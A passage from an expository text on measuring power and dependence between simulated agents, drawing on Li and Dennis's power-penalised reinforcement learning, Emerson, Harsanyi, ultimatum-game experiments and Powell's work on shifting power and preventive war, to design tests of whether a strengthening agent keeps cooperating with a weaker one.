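| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two players who care only about their payoffs both play X and each receive 3, but either could then reduce the other's payoff by 3 by switching to Z. A player who chooses Y receives only 2, but the other has no power over it. Li and Dennis subtract λ times the other's power from a player's payoff, where λ is the weight given to that power. X is then worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the player should choose Y if λ is greater than 1/3. Choosing Y removes the other player's power without changing that player's abilities. Similarly, K's power over D can fall because D has learned to protect itself, even if K has lost none of its abilities.

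Li and Dennis then trained two cooks to make soup from either three onions or three tomatoes. One could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. They could share a nearby pot or use private pots farther away, and neither could remove an ingredient from a pot. The best plan gave one cook the nearby pot and produced nine soups, but the other cook passed that pot and could spoil its soup with one wrong ingredient. Using only the private pots produced eight soups and avoided this risk.

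Training agents with the power penalty at λ = 0.25 lowered their reward by about a tenth, from 105 points to 94. It also cut the total power over each cook during a game by more than half, from 217 to 86 for one and from 204 to 77 for the other.

In a second version, the ingredients were chemicals, and mixing them caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Agents trained without the power penalty still earned a reward of 105, but their average power totals were about 140,000 and 242,000. With λ = 0.0001, the power penalty brought both totals below 140 and again reduced the reward to 94. The reward did not reflect the danger, because an agent's ability to cause an explosion lowers the reward only when the agent uses that ability.

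Within a single round, the measure initially puts K's power over D at 2 − (−1) = 3, because D receives 2 if both cooperate and −1 if K takes its worst action, withholding care. At the end of path B, K can withhold care and destroy the shelter in the same round, leaving D with −8, so K's power over D rises to 2 − (−8) = 10. The measure doesn't change on path A or path C.

### Comparing K's best and worst actions

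Li and Dennis wanted agents to guard against partners that might fail or turn hostile, so it made sense to compare the worst case with the partner's usual behaviour. But this comparison can mislead in a test of K's motives. At the start, the measure puts K's power over D at 3 if K normally cares for D, but at 0 if K normally doesn't, because K then has no worse action available. If K betrays D, the measure falls to 0 just as K begins using its power.

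An experimenter can avoid this by ignoring what K usually does and subtracting D's payoff under K's worst action from its payoff under K's best action:

range of control = max over K's actions a of V_D(a) − min over K's actions a of V_D(a).

Schopler, a social psychologist whom Wildschut and Insko quote, had already defined a person's power over someone else as the range of outcomes through which that person could move them. The next table compares the two measures at the end of path B, when the shelter is standing and D supplies goods.

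| What K would usually do this round | D's payoff | 1-step adversarial power | Range of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for D and leave the shelter | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Withhold care and leave the shelter | −1 | 7 | 10 |
| Care for D and destroy the shelter | −5 | 3 | 10 |
| Withhold care and destroy the shelter | −8 | 0 | 10 |

The range stays at 10 within the round, but it can fall in the next one. If K destroys the shelter and D can't rebuild it, K can only give or withhold care from then on, and the range drops to 3. This drop reflects a real loss of power, because K no longer has a shelter to destroy.

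The range alone doesn't show whether K can harm D, because K could also reach a range of 10 by learning only to provide care worth 10. An experimenter should therefore report D's best and worst payoffs as well as the range. K could use a worst case of −8 to threaten D (see the later comparison of measures).

### Harm that takes more than one step

Because Li and Dennis's measure counts future rewards, it can capture lasting damage from a single action. If the shelter saves D 0.7 in every round, starting with the current one, and δ = 0.9, losing it lowers D's discounted total reward by 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. An experimenter who looked only at the current round would record a loss of 0.7.

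The measure doesn't register harm that takes several hostile actions. If K has to fetch a torch, walk to the shelter and set it on fire, one step towards the torch doesn't reduce D's reward, because K is assumed to return to its usual policy afterwards. K's measured power would jump from 3 to 10 when K reached the shelter with a lit torch, although K could have started the journey at any time. Li and Dennis leave hostile plans of several steps to future work. An experimenter could cover them by training two extra policies for K, one to maximise D's total reward over n steps and one to minimise it, and using the difference between the two totals as the range.

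Over long horizons, an agent's loss also depends on how the agents react to each other. Suppose one missed round of care leads both agents to stop helping permanently. D loses 3 in that round and the 2 it would have received in every later one, for a total of 3 + 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 21. Only the first 3 comes directly from K's action, and D might avoid much of the other 18 by forgiving K. To separate the direct loss from the loss caused by reactions, an experimenter can calculate the total once with D's later actions held fixed and once with D free to react.

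### Control over several dependents

If K has several dependents, the experimenter has to decide how to combine K's power over each of them. Li and Dennis faced a related problem, how to combine the power that several agents hold over one. They used the average but left open which method was best. K's average power is 3 whether it can make each of ten dependents lose 3 or make one lose 30 and the other nine lose nothing.

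Adding up K's ranges of control over individual dependents can overstate what K can do at once. Suppose K can withhold care from all ten dependents in a round but destroy only one shelter. Its range of control over each dependent is 10, so the ranges add up to 100. But the group loses 30 if K withholds care from everyone and 7 if K destroys one shelter, so K can make the group lose at most 37 in a round. To find that figure, the experimenter has to search for the action that is worst for the whole group, not the worst action for each dependent separately.

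Dahl doubted that any single scale could combine the number of people someone controls, the strength of that control and the behaviour it covers. He could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students parking near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought any answer about which of them had more power would be arbitrary. Part of this is easier in a simulation, where the experimenter can use payoffs to measure an examination and a parking fine in the same units. But the experimenter must still decide whether a large loss for one dependent matters as much as small losses for many, so it is safer to report both K's range over each dependent and the largest loss K can impose on the group.

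### Forcing actions in copied runs

An experimenter who waits for K to harm D may wait indefinitely. One of Li and Dennis's training methods had a similar problem because it inserted hostile actions at random. In the version with explosions, the probability was only 0.0001 per step, or about once in every 95 games. After training with this method, the total power over the two cooks was about 297,000 and 78,000. The more successful method accounted for a possible hostile action at every step, whether or not anyone took it.

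In a simulation that the experimenter can save and restart, the range of control can be measured as follows:

1. Save the state of the world and make a copy for each action open to K.
2. Force K to take a different action in each copy, then let all the agents follow their usual policies.
3. Add up D's discounted rewards in each copy, and repeat the whole procedure to average out chance.
4. Subtract D's lowest average from its highest.

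The experimenter chooses K's action, so D's earlier behaviour cannot explain the differences between copies. This removes the ambiguity in Dahl's example of the company president.

Chance can exaggerate the range, however, because the experimenter picks the highest and lowest of several noisy averages. If K has six actions and none of them affects D, but each average has a standard error of 0.5, the measured range will be about 1.3. The experimenter can correct this by using half the runs to choose the best and worst actions and the other half to measure the difference between them.

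The method also requires a lot of computation. Li and Dennis tried every action and ran each game to the end, but this was so slow that they did it only once every several hundred training iterations. In between, they used a network trained to find the worst action and estimated the later rewards instead of playing the game out. Such a network can underestimate K's power if it misses the worst action, so the experimenter should check it against a full search in some states.

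The same procedure can measure D's control over K. If the experimenter forces D to supply goods in one copy and withhold them in another, K's payoffs in that round differ by 4 − w.

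## How much the stronger agent still needs the weaker

On path C, K comes to need D less but gains no new ability to affect D. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this kind of need in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to studies that ranked the members of a community by power, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another. Saying that someone has power therefore means little until we know over whom.

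### Power as the other party's dependence

In Emerson's theory, A's dependence on B grows with how much A wants what B can provide, and shrinks as A finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere. If the alternative is costly, A stays more dependent. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries, and it equals B's dependence on A:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

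Emerson left how the two factors combine as a question for experiments. In the worked example, the payoffs determine how they combine, so K's dependence on D is the leverage b − w, where b is the value of the goods to K and w is what K can get without D.

Leverage can therefore fall either because K gains ability or because K values D's goods less. If K came to value D's goods less, so that b fell from 4 to 1 while w stayed at 0, leverage would be 1. A self-interested K would then stop cooperating at any δ below 1, even though it had gained no ability. An experimenter who gives K a new goal halfway through a run could accidentally push K past the breakdown point.

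Emerson also defined power advantage as one party's power minus the other's. The next table shows K's power advantage, with the shelter on path B counted as something D depends on K to leave standing.

| | D's dependence on K | K's dependence on D | K's power advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| End of path A | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| End of path B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| End of path C | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

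K's advantage grows most on path B, but a self-interested K has no new reason to stop cooperating there unless it uses the shelter as a threat. To find the point where cooperation breaks down, an experimenter needs to measure K's own dependence on the weaker agent, not the difference between the two agents' dependence.

Emerson expected one-sided relations to be unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker one reacts. In his example, two children have only each other to play with and take turns. A third child moves in and befriends only the first, who now needs the second child less and gradually dominates their games. The second child can lose interest in playing or look for other friends. Another option is to flatter the first child, who then values the friendship more, or to join with the third child so that the two deal with the first as one.

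Dependents that learn could do all of these things during a test, and the last two raise K's dependence. Suppose that at the end of path C, D starts to praise K, and K values the praise at 0.5 a round. Leverage rises from 0.8 to 1.3, which is enough for a self-interested K to cooperate at δ = 0.9. An experimenter who counted only the goods would mistake K's cooperation for kindness. Emerson notes that prestige is easy to give, so a D that learns might well discover this tactic.

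### What it costs to use power

Emerson's definition doesn't include what A gives up by using its power. The economist John Harsanyi added this in the same year, in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (Harsanyi, 1962). He argued that a measure of power should include what A gives up to acquire or use its power, and what B would lose by refusing, as well as how far A can change B's behaviour. He called the first the cost of A's power and the second the strength of A's power.

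K can put pressure on D by withholding care. Suppose this ends cooperation for good and δ = 0.9. D then loses 21 in total, whatever the value of w, so the strength of K's power stays the same along path C. K gives up future cooperation worth 30 but receives 4 in the first round and w in each later one. Overall, K loses 26 at w = 0 but gains 2.8 at the end of path C. The cost of K's power, which is this net loss, reaches zero at w = 2.89, the breakdown point.

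When two parties can put pressure on each other, as K and D can, Harsanyi used a somewhat different measure from game theory. A companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (Harsanyi, 1962), extended his approach to larger groups. Rausser and Swinnen credit the two papers with bringing mathematical reasoning into the theory of social power.

### Dependence networks

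In the 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte, Jaime Sichman and others brought dependence into multi-agent simulation. In their models, an agent records every other agent's goals, actions and resources, and uses this record to build a dependence network, a map of who needs whom and for what. If K wants bread and only D has flour, the network contains a link from K to D for flour.

*On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau) describes how agents can reason with such information. *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) presents a simulated system in which agents use the information to form coalitions.

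A dependence network can show an experimenter where to look for leverage. In a world with many goods, it might reveal that K can now grow its own food but still can't repair its tools without D. However, a simple link shows only that K needs D, not how much. On path C, the link for goods would disappear either as soon as K could make anything at all or only when w reached 4, depending on how the experimenter defined K's goal. A self-interested K wouldn't stop cooperating at either point. *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* makes the related criticism that work on dependence concentrated on identifying who depends on whom and mostly left predictions to computer simulation. It proposes using game theory to make those predictions.

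Conte and Castelfranchi also distinguished objective dependence, meaning who actually needs whom, from believed dependence. If K could feed itself but has never tried, it may keep cooperating because it believes it needs D.

### Measuring leverage by making dependents withdraw

In most simulations, nobody has written down b or w. The experimenter could force D to withhold its goods for one round and record K's loss, but K would still be following its old habits. A K that has always collected food from D's barn will keep walking to the empty barn, so the loss will look larger than it needs to be. To find w, the experimenter has to give K time to learn to live without D:

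1. Save the simulation at the level of power in question and make three copies.
2. In the first copy, leave every policy unchanged, check that K and its dependents are cooperating, and record K's average payoff per round.
3. In the second copy, make the dependents help whatever K does. Train K until its payoff stops rising, then record the payoff.
4. In the third copy, make the dependents refuse all help. Train K in the same way and record its payoff.
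5. Discard the copies and continue the original run.

At the start of the worked example, the three payoffs are 3, 4 and 0. The leverage is the second payoff minus the third, which is 4. The second minus the first is 1, the amount K saves each round by not caring for D. We can use these two differences and δ to check whether the condition δ(b − w) ≥ c holds.

Comparing the first copy with the third gives a leverage of 3 instead of 4, because K also stops paying for care once D has withdrawn. An experimenter who used 3 would place the breakdown point at w = 1.89 instead of 2.89, and would mistake a self-interested K for a kind one at any w between those values.

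The dependents in the third copy must stay in the world and do everything except help K. If the experimenter removed them, K might take over their land and food, and w would come out too high. K's training should also reward only its own material payoff. If the reward included D's welfare, the result would reflect both K's need for D and its regard for D. A language-model agent may have no reward function to train on. The experimenter could then train a separate learner with the same abilities in its place.

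### Too little relearning

If K has too little time to relearn in the third copy, it will look more dependent than it is. Suppose w is really 3, but a half-trained K earns only 2.4. The measured leverage is then 1.6 instead of 1, and at δ = 0.9 the experimenter concludes that K still needs D, when a self-interested K would already gain by betraying D. If K is still caring for D, the experimenter will wrongly dismiss its regard for D as self-interest.

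Too little relearning in the second copy can cause the opposite error. If K keeps caring for D out of habit, it earns 3 instead of 4. An experimenter who already knows from the rules that caring lowers K's earnings by 1 will then underestimate leverage by 1 and again place the breakdown point too early. To check for both errors, the experimenter can train K for twice as long, and from several starting policies, and see whether the results change.

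The payoffs K earns while it relearns are also worth recording. If K betrays D at the end of path C and immediately earns 3.2 a round, it receives a total worth 32.8, compared with 30 from cooperation. If it earned nothing in the first round after the betrayal, the total would fall to 29.9, and K would do better to keep cooperating. An agent that can plan ahead or has practised living alone may avoid this loss, but one that learns only by trial and error will not.

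Even with enough training, the procedure measures only K's objective dependence on D. The original K has never been without D, so it may misjudge how well it would do without it. The experimenter can estimate K's believed dependence separately, for example from a learning agent's predictions of its own future rewards or from a language model's answers to questions.

### Other partners and joint withdrawal

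When K has several dependents, its loss depends on how many withdraw. Suppose K has five dependents, each able to supply up to half the goods K can use. The full supply is worth 4, w is 0, and caring for each dependent takes 0.5 a round from K. If one dependent withdraws, the others make up the difference and K loses nothing. Each dependent therefore has a leverage of 0, yet K would have nothing if all five withdrew.

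Adding up individual leverages can also give too large a total. If K needs one dependent to grow grain and another to mill it, either can deprive K of all its bread. If the bread is worth 4, the two leverages add up to 8, although K can't lose more than 4. An experimenter should therefore measure K's loss when each dependent withdraws alone, when all withdraw together, and when any group that might plausibly act together withdraws.

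The figure that matters to K depends on how the dependents respond to a betrayal. If each of the five withdraws only when K mistreats it, K can stop caring for three of them without losing any goods. If all five withdraw after any betrayal, K loses everyone's help however many it betrays, so if it betrays any, it does best to stop caring for all five at once. It then compares the group's leverage with the 2.5 a round that caring for all five takes. At δ = 0.9, cooperation requires 0.9(4 − w) ≥ 2.5, which holds until w reaches 1.22.

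The third copy also has to include any replacements K could find. If newcomers arrive every few rounds in the original run but not in the copy, K will seem to need its current dependents more than it does.

### Bargaining with a weaker veto

Experiments with people show that how well the stronger side treats the weaker depends closely on the weaker side's leverage. Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer divides a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the division. The responder has leverage because a rejection leaves both players with nothing. In the dictator game, the other player can't reject the division and so has no leverage.

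Matarazzo, Pizzini and Greco (2020) review results from ultimatum and dictator games in *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*. Most ultimatum proposers offer between 40% and 50% of the money. Dictators give 25% on average, with about a third giving nothing and about 17% splitting the money equally. Many studies that compared the two games directly found that dictators offered less. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* likewise reports that offers were higher when receivers had a veto and that dictators often offered nothing.

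One of these two games gives the weaker player a full veto, and the other gives none. In *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, Suleiman introduced a version that allows a partial veto. A rejection multiplies both players' shares by a number called delta, which is unrelated to the discount factor. When delta is 0, a rejection destroys everything, as in the ordinary ultimatum game. When it is 0.9, each player loses only a tenth of their share. Offers tended to fall as delta rose.

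To test motives, the experimenter also needs to know how much each proposer cares about others. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) began by measuring this in both experiments reported in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*. Students made nine choices about how to divide points between themselves and a stranger who couldn't respond. The researchers classed students as "prosocial" if they mostly chose equal shares and the largest joint total, and as "proself" if they mostly chose to maximise their own points or their lead over the stranger.

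The students then made an offer out of 100 chips. One experiment, with 160 classified students, set delta at either 0 or 0.9. In the other, with 103, each chip was worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder, and only some responders knew this. The table shows the average number of chips offered.

| Proposers | Rejection destroys everything | Rejection destroys a tenth | Responder knows the chips' values | Responder does not know |
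|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 48.4 | 44.8 | 59.1 | 55.6 |
| Proself | 45.8 | 31.7 | 57.9 | 43.5 |

When responders had a full veto and full information, the two kinds of proposer made similar offers. Only the proself students offered significantly less when the responder was weak or uninformed. Those who faced a weak responder expected their offers to disappoint and thought a rejection more likely, but a rejection would have reduced their payoff only slightly. A test of K's motives relies on this pattern, which appeared in people whose regard for others the researchers had measured in a separate task.

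Across all the students, the average offer fell from 47.3 to 38.7 when the veto became weak. This average combines two groups that behaved differently, and offers varied a lot even among the proself students, whose offers to weak responders had a standard deviation of 19. An average can therefore fall gradually because each agent stops cooperating at a different point. To find one K's breakdown point, an experimenter has to test that K at many levels of power rather than average over different agents.

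Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, also separated behaviour from regard for others. They varied the game's payoffs so that power favoured the proposer, the responder or neither. Offers and acceptance rates changed systematically with power, but the amount of money participants donated, a measure of their regard for others, did not. Responders also accepted low offers unusually often.

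*Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review, reports that responders who see their position as weak are more likely to accept unfair offers. If D learns, it might similarly stop withdrawing its help after a betrayal. K could then exploit D even while losing D's help would still harm K a lot. This is another reason to program D's response.

### When responders have to act together

In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) varied how easily the weaker side could act as a group. They put 256 students into fixed groups of one proposer and three responders for 20 rounds. In each round, the proposer divided 100 points and had to give each responder at least 10. From the third round, the responders could contribute points to a common pot to try to take away whatever the proposer had kept. The chance of success rose with the size of the pot, up to 95%.

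In the easy condition, even a small pot gave a good chance of success. In the hard condition, the responders had little chance unless all three contributed the maximum. A fourth set of groups could not reject offers. An equal split would have given the three responders 75 points in total.

| Rejecting an offer | Groups | Average points given to the three responders | Successful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
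| Easy | 20 | 65.8 | 120 |
| Medium | 12 | 62.6 | 51 |
| Hard | 16 | 52.4 | 5 |
| Impossible | 16 | 51.2 | – |

Proposers gave more where rejection was easier, though in direct comparisons only the easy and impossible conditions differed significantly. They responded to the threat as soon as they learned of it. In the easy condition, the average offer rose from 56.0 in the second round to 67.4 in the third, before any responder could reject an offer. Later offers did not change significantly after a successful rejection. So D's leverage may affect K before D ever punishes K, at least if K understands the rules.

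The weaker side changed too, as responders in the hard condition came to accept lower offers over the course of the game. A responder in the easy condition had a good chance of rejecting an offer without the others' help, but in the hard condition the three responders had much leverage only as a group. An experimenter who tested each of them separately would miss that leverage.

### Strong and weak punishers

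Researchers can also vary leverage by changing how much damage the weaker side can do by punishing. In Bone and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator was still profitable within the round if a weak partner punished it, but not if a strong partner did.

Both strong and weak players cooperated more with partners who could do them more harm. Strong players cooperated slightly less with weak partners than with strong ones. Weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds with strong partners and in 70% with weak ones.

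Actual punishment was less useful than these figures suggest. A strong player that had just exploited a strong partner returned to cooperation 71% of the time if the partner did nothing, but only 22% of the time if the partner punished it. Punishment did not increase cooperation in any pairing. The strong partner's advantage may therefore have come more from the threat of punishment than from its use.

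Weak players sat out 19% of rounds with strong partners and 12% with weak ones. These brief withdrawals appeared to make a partner who had defected less likely to start cooperating again. So if an experimenter programs D to withdraw after K betrays it, the withdrawal may do little to bring K back to cooperation, even if the prospect of it deters K from defecting in the first place.

In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016), 120 students played in pairs and chose in each round how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Both players earned one unit per second until the one with the shorter time stopped and took a bonus of 6 units. If they chose the same time, they shared the bonus. Two players who chose five seconds earned 8 units each, but a player who chose four seconds against a partner's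 five earned 10 and left the partner with 4.

A weak partner could punish this by taking away 1, which still left a gain of 1 over full cooperation. A strong partner could take away 6, which turned the gain into a loss of 4. Strong and weak players chose shorter times with weak partners than with strong ones. Punishment by strong players again failed to increase cooperation. These results suggest that K might respond to falling leverage by giving less care before it stops giving any. A record of only whether K gave care would miss that reduction.

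In both experiments, a weak partner had less leverage than a strong one but never had none, because it could still refuse to cooperate.

### A possible rise at zero power

*Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf et al., 2008) used a modified ultimatum game to test what happens when one player loses all leverage. The players who divided the money offered less as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but they offered more when recipients had no power at all. The paper attributes this increase to the dividing players seeing the situation differently and feeling socially responsible for a powerless recipient. Recipients did not expect this and preferred having some power to none.

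The evidence is mixed on whether K's care rises when D becomes powerless. Matarazzo and colleagues cite one other study in which dictators offered more than ultimatum proposers, but in many comparisons dictators offered less. Gordon and Puurtinen's proposers gave about the same whether rejection was hard or impossible. An experimenter has to allow for the rise but can't assume it.

Suppose K does behave this way, and the experimenter tests it only at w = 0, where D's leverage is 4, and at w = 4, where D has none. K might care for D in both cases, and the experimenter would conclude that K's care doesn't depend on its power. But K might neglect D at w = 3.5, where D still has a little leverage. If the experimenter instead tests only up to w = 3.5 and sees care decline steadily, they may predict that K will abandon D once D is powerless, when in fact K would start caring for D again.

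A K that shows such a pattern must value D's payoff more once D is powerless, because no fixed regard for D can explain both choices. If δ = 0.9 and K values D's payoff at a constant fraction α of its own, K will stop caring for D at w = 3.2 only if α is below about 0.13, but caring for D at w = 4 requires α to be at least 1/3.

If K cares for D when D has no leverage, that is still evidence against pure self-interest, as long as K expects no reward from onlookers or the experimenter. But it doesn't show how K would treat a dependent that can still resist a little. On path C, an experimenter should therefore test K at several values of w between 2.89 and 4, where a self-interested K would have stopped cooperating but D is not yet powerless, and again at 4 or above.

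## Gradual and sudden growth of power

The breakdown point of w = 2.89 applies when K's stand-alone payoff, w, is constant. During a test w changes, so K's reasons for caring for D depend on where w is heading as well as on its current level. Cooperation can therefore stop in different rounds in two runs that both end at w = 3.2, even if K has the same motives in both.

### Choices in a power trajectory

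A power trajectory is the path that a measure of power takes over a run. An experimenter designing one has to decide whether K is given its power or earns it, whether the power grows smoothly or in steps, whether the agents expect the growth, and whether K can lose the power again.

Power that K earns is harder to interpret than power the experimenter assigns. Suppose K learns from each delivery of D's goods, so that w rises by 0.1 after every round in which D supplies. Betraying D would then end K's growth as well as its supply, which gives K an extra reason to wait. At δ = 0.9, a self-interested K keeps caring for D until w passes 3.69. An experimenter who expected K to stop at 2.89 would see it still caring for D at w = 3.3 and wrongly conclude that it had some regard for D.

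In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell makes a similar distinction for states. Power can shift for outside reasons, such as different rates of economic growth, or because one side's concession makes the other stronger and leads to further demands. D makes this kind of concession if its goods help K learn to live without D.

If K can lose its power, it may need D later. Suppose w is 3.2 now, but K knows that w will fall back to 0 for good. If K has at most 22 more rounds at 3.2, it does better to keep caring for D, because a betrayal would leave K with nothing once w falls. An experimenter who plans to lower w during the run should therefore not let K find out about the plan.

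### Timing when the agents can or cannot see ahead

Suppose w starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 a round. If δ = 0.9 and K treats each round's w as permanent, it cares for D up to round 28 and stops in round 29, when w reaches 2.9.

If K knows that w will keep rising, it behaves almost the same way, as long as D supplies goods until the first betrayal. By betraying D in this round instead of the next, K saves 1 now and loses 4 − w in the next round. K therefore applies the usual condition to the next round's w, and first betrays D in round 28.

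D's foresight makes a much bigger difference. Suppose w is 0 until round 20, then jumps to 3.2 and stays there, and both agents know this in advance. From round 20 a self-interested K will not give care, so D will not supply goods. In round 19, neither agent has later cooperation to protect, and each gains 1 by withholding help, so both withhold it. The same reasoning applies to round 18, and so on back to the first round. Cooperation never begins, although K depends completely on D for 19 rounds. A smooth rise that both agents foresee has the same effect, because both can work out when K would stop.

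People respond to knowing when a game will end. Tingley reports in *The Dark Side of the Future* that Dal Bó ran games with a known last round and games with a random end, both with the same average length, and found that the number of rounds alone did not explain cooperation.

The unravelling also depends on care being all or nothing. If K and D can settle on 60% of the usual care after the jump, K will receive 3.4 a round from then on instead of 3.2, and D will receive 0.8 instead of nothing. Both then have something to lose in round 19. K can expect a total of 33.6 from cooperating in that round and 32.8 from betraying D, so cooperation can survive in every round before and after the jump.

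If the jump comes by chance, there is no last round from which to reason backwards. Suppose that in each round w jumps from 0 to 3.2 with probability h, and that both agents see the jump before they act. A betrayal saves K 1 now. It costs K goods worth 4 in the next round, but only if the jump has not happened by then, since K would lose D's help after a jump anyway. K therefore cooperates until the jump as long as

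0.9(1 − h) × 4 ≥ 1,

which holds for h up to about 0.72. D has less to gain from cooperation and would stop first, at any h above about 0.63.

With h = 0.05, the jump takes 20 rounds to come on average, and cooperation can last until it does. If both agents instead know that the jump will come in round 20, cooperation can collapse at once. Even a small chance of a jump lowers the breakdown point slightly. If w is already above 0 and h is 0.1, K needs 0.9 × 0.9 × (4 − w) ≥ 1, so cooperation breaks down at w = 2.77 instead of 2.89.

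### When the declining side strikes first

Political scientists have studied foreseen shifts in power mainly to explain wars. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so both would usually prefer some peaceful division to fighting. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, asks why the two sides sometimes fail to agree on one even when neither knows anything the other doesn't.

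In the models he reviews, two sides share a flow of benefits but cannot commit to how they will divide it in the future. Either side can use force to secure a share, but this destroys part of the flow. The side that is strong today would accept peace if the other promised it enough. But it can only be sure of getting what is available today. Anything more has to come later, when the other side may be strong enough to break its promise.

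The condition for failure compares minmax payoffs, the least that each player can be held to. Let M be a side's minmax payoff over all the rounds still to come, and B the most the two sides could have between them. Agreement must fail if

δ × M(rising side, next round) − M(rising side, now) > B − [M(rising side, now) + M(declining side, now)].

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each party has received as much as it could secure alone. When the shift exceeds the surplus, no peaceful division can satisfy both parties.

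For example, two states share territory worth 1 a round. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the territory is worth 10 in total. If the states fight, the winner takes all of it from then on, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 a round from the fighting. The rising state would win with probability 0.3 today and 0.6 from the next round on.

- If the declining state attacks today, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a round, for a total of 6.
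- If it waits, the rising state can attack in the next round and expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a round, which is worth 5 then and 4.5 today.

Together the two states can claim 6 + 4.5 = 10.5, but there is only 10 to divide. In terms of the condition, the shift is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, because the rising state could get 2 by fighting today, and the surplus is only 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. The declining state therefore does better to attack now, even if the rising state offers it everything for one round.

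Powell finds this mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and party politics. In one model of civil war, the government is occasionally weak but will probably recover soon. Rebels fight while it is weak because it would not keep any promise it made. A party that expects to lose the next election may lock its policies in place, even though this makes them less effective. Powell's condition can't hold when the players face the same game in every round, because nobody's minmax payoff grows.

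In Powell's model, the declining side attacks, whereas on path C the experimenter expects the rising side, K, to end cooperation. D has no reason to strike first because its minmax payoff is 0 both before and after K's growth, so it can't secure anything by force.

A richer simulation might give D such an option. Suppose K is building a workshop that will raise w to 3.2, and D can burn it down. At δ = 0.9, the later rounds of lasting cooperation are worth 18 to D. If K would go on cooperating after the fire, D would gain by burning the workshop even if doing so lowered its own payoff by 10. The experimenter would then see the weaker agent attack a partner that had always treated it well, and would learn nothing about how K would have used its power. It is therefore safer to leave such actions out of a test of K's motives, or to program D not to use them.

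Powell doubts that many real shifts in power are large enough to meet his condition. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he points out that a country can offset part of an economic shock by moving resources into its army. He had earlier noted that power can change hands much faster in a legislature, where a weak party may suddenly win a majority. An experimenter can raise K's payoff by any amount in a single round, so simulated agents may face far more abrupt shifts than most countries.

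### Slow shifts and bargains about power

If the rising state's chance of victory grows by only 0.1 in the next round, from 0.3 to 0.4, the declining state can claim 6 and the rising state 2.7. These add up to 8.7, so that step does not rule out peace. But if the chance keeps growing by 0.1 a round, it reaches 0.8 after five rounds. The rising state can then claim 7, which is worth 4.13 today. Adding the 6 that the declining state can claim now gives 10.13, again more than there is to divide, so peace can't last through all five rounds even though no single step meets Powell's condition.

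The political scientist Colin Krainin (2015) finds more generally that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, and that the war may break out only after some delay. Splitting a large shift into small steps therefore does not guarantee peace if the agents can foresee the whole series.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why the rising state doesn't agree to grow less. He adds this option to a two-round bargaining model by letting each offer divide military resources as well as territory. The division of resources determines who would probably win a war in the next round, so the rising state can make its promise about that round believable by giving up enough resources now. Chadefaux proves that war then never occurs in equilibrium, however large the expected shift in power. One of his historical cases is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which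 limited the signatories' fleets and led to the destruction of 15 existing and 11 unfinished ships.

K can have the same reason to limit itself. If both agents know that w will jump to 3.2 in round 20, cooperation breaks down from the first round. K then gets nothing for 19 rounds and 3.2 a round afterwards, which is worth only 4.3 at the start. If K can bind itself never to let w rise above 2.89, it can cooperate throughout and receive a total worth 30. A self-interested K would accept that limit, so when an experiment lets agents choose how much power to acquire, K's turning power down is not in itself evidence of kindness.

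Chadefaux also describes cases where such bargains fail. A state can't hand over its soldiers' training, morale or knowledge, and some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, can't be divided. Similarly, K could return a field to D but not what it has learned about farming. Bargains can also fail when the benefits themselves bring power, as territory does, and the two sides differ in patience. A rising state that cares little about the future will not give up territory today to reassure a declining state that cares a great deal about the future.

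### Laboratory tests with people

Tingley tested the theory of preventive war with 72 students. In each round, player A proposed how to divide $1 with player B. If B accepted, they divided it and might play another round. If B rejected, a lottery gave one of them the full $1 in that round and all later ones, and both lost $0.20. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from the second round on. Everyone knew about this change in advance.

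The chance of another round, δ, was 30% for half the students and 70% for the other half. With δ = 0.7, B should reject every first offer, because B can expect about $2.13 from rejecting but at most $1.56 from accepting the full sum and then dealing with a stronger A. With δ = 0.3, the future matters less, so B should accept $0.73.

The students played against each possible partner once, then went through all the partners again. The table shows how often B rejected the first offer.

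| Size of first offer | First series, δ = 0.3 | First series, δ = 0.7 | Second series, δ = 0.3 | Second series, δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 55% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| At least $0.50 | 38% | 48% | 45% | 61% |
| At least $0.70 | 24% | 43% | 35% | 61% |

Players rejected generous offers clearly more often when the future mattered more. Across all offers, the rejection rate did not differ in the first series, and the difference in the second was only marginally significant (p = 0.08, one-sided test). The overall rates understate the effect because players in position A made larger offers when δ was 0.7.

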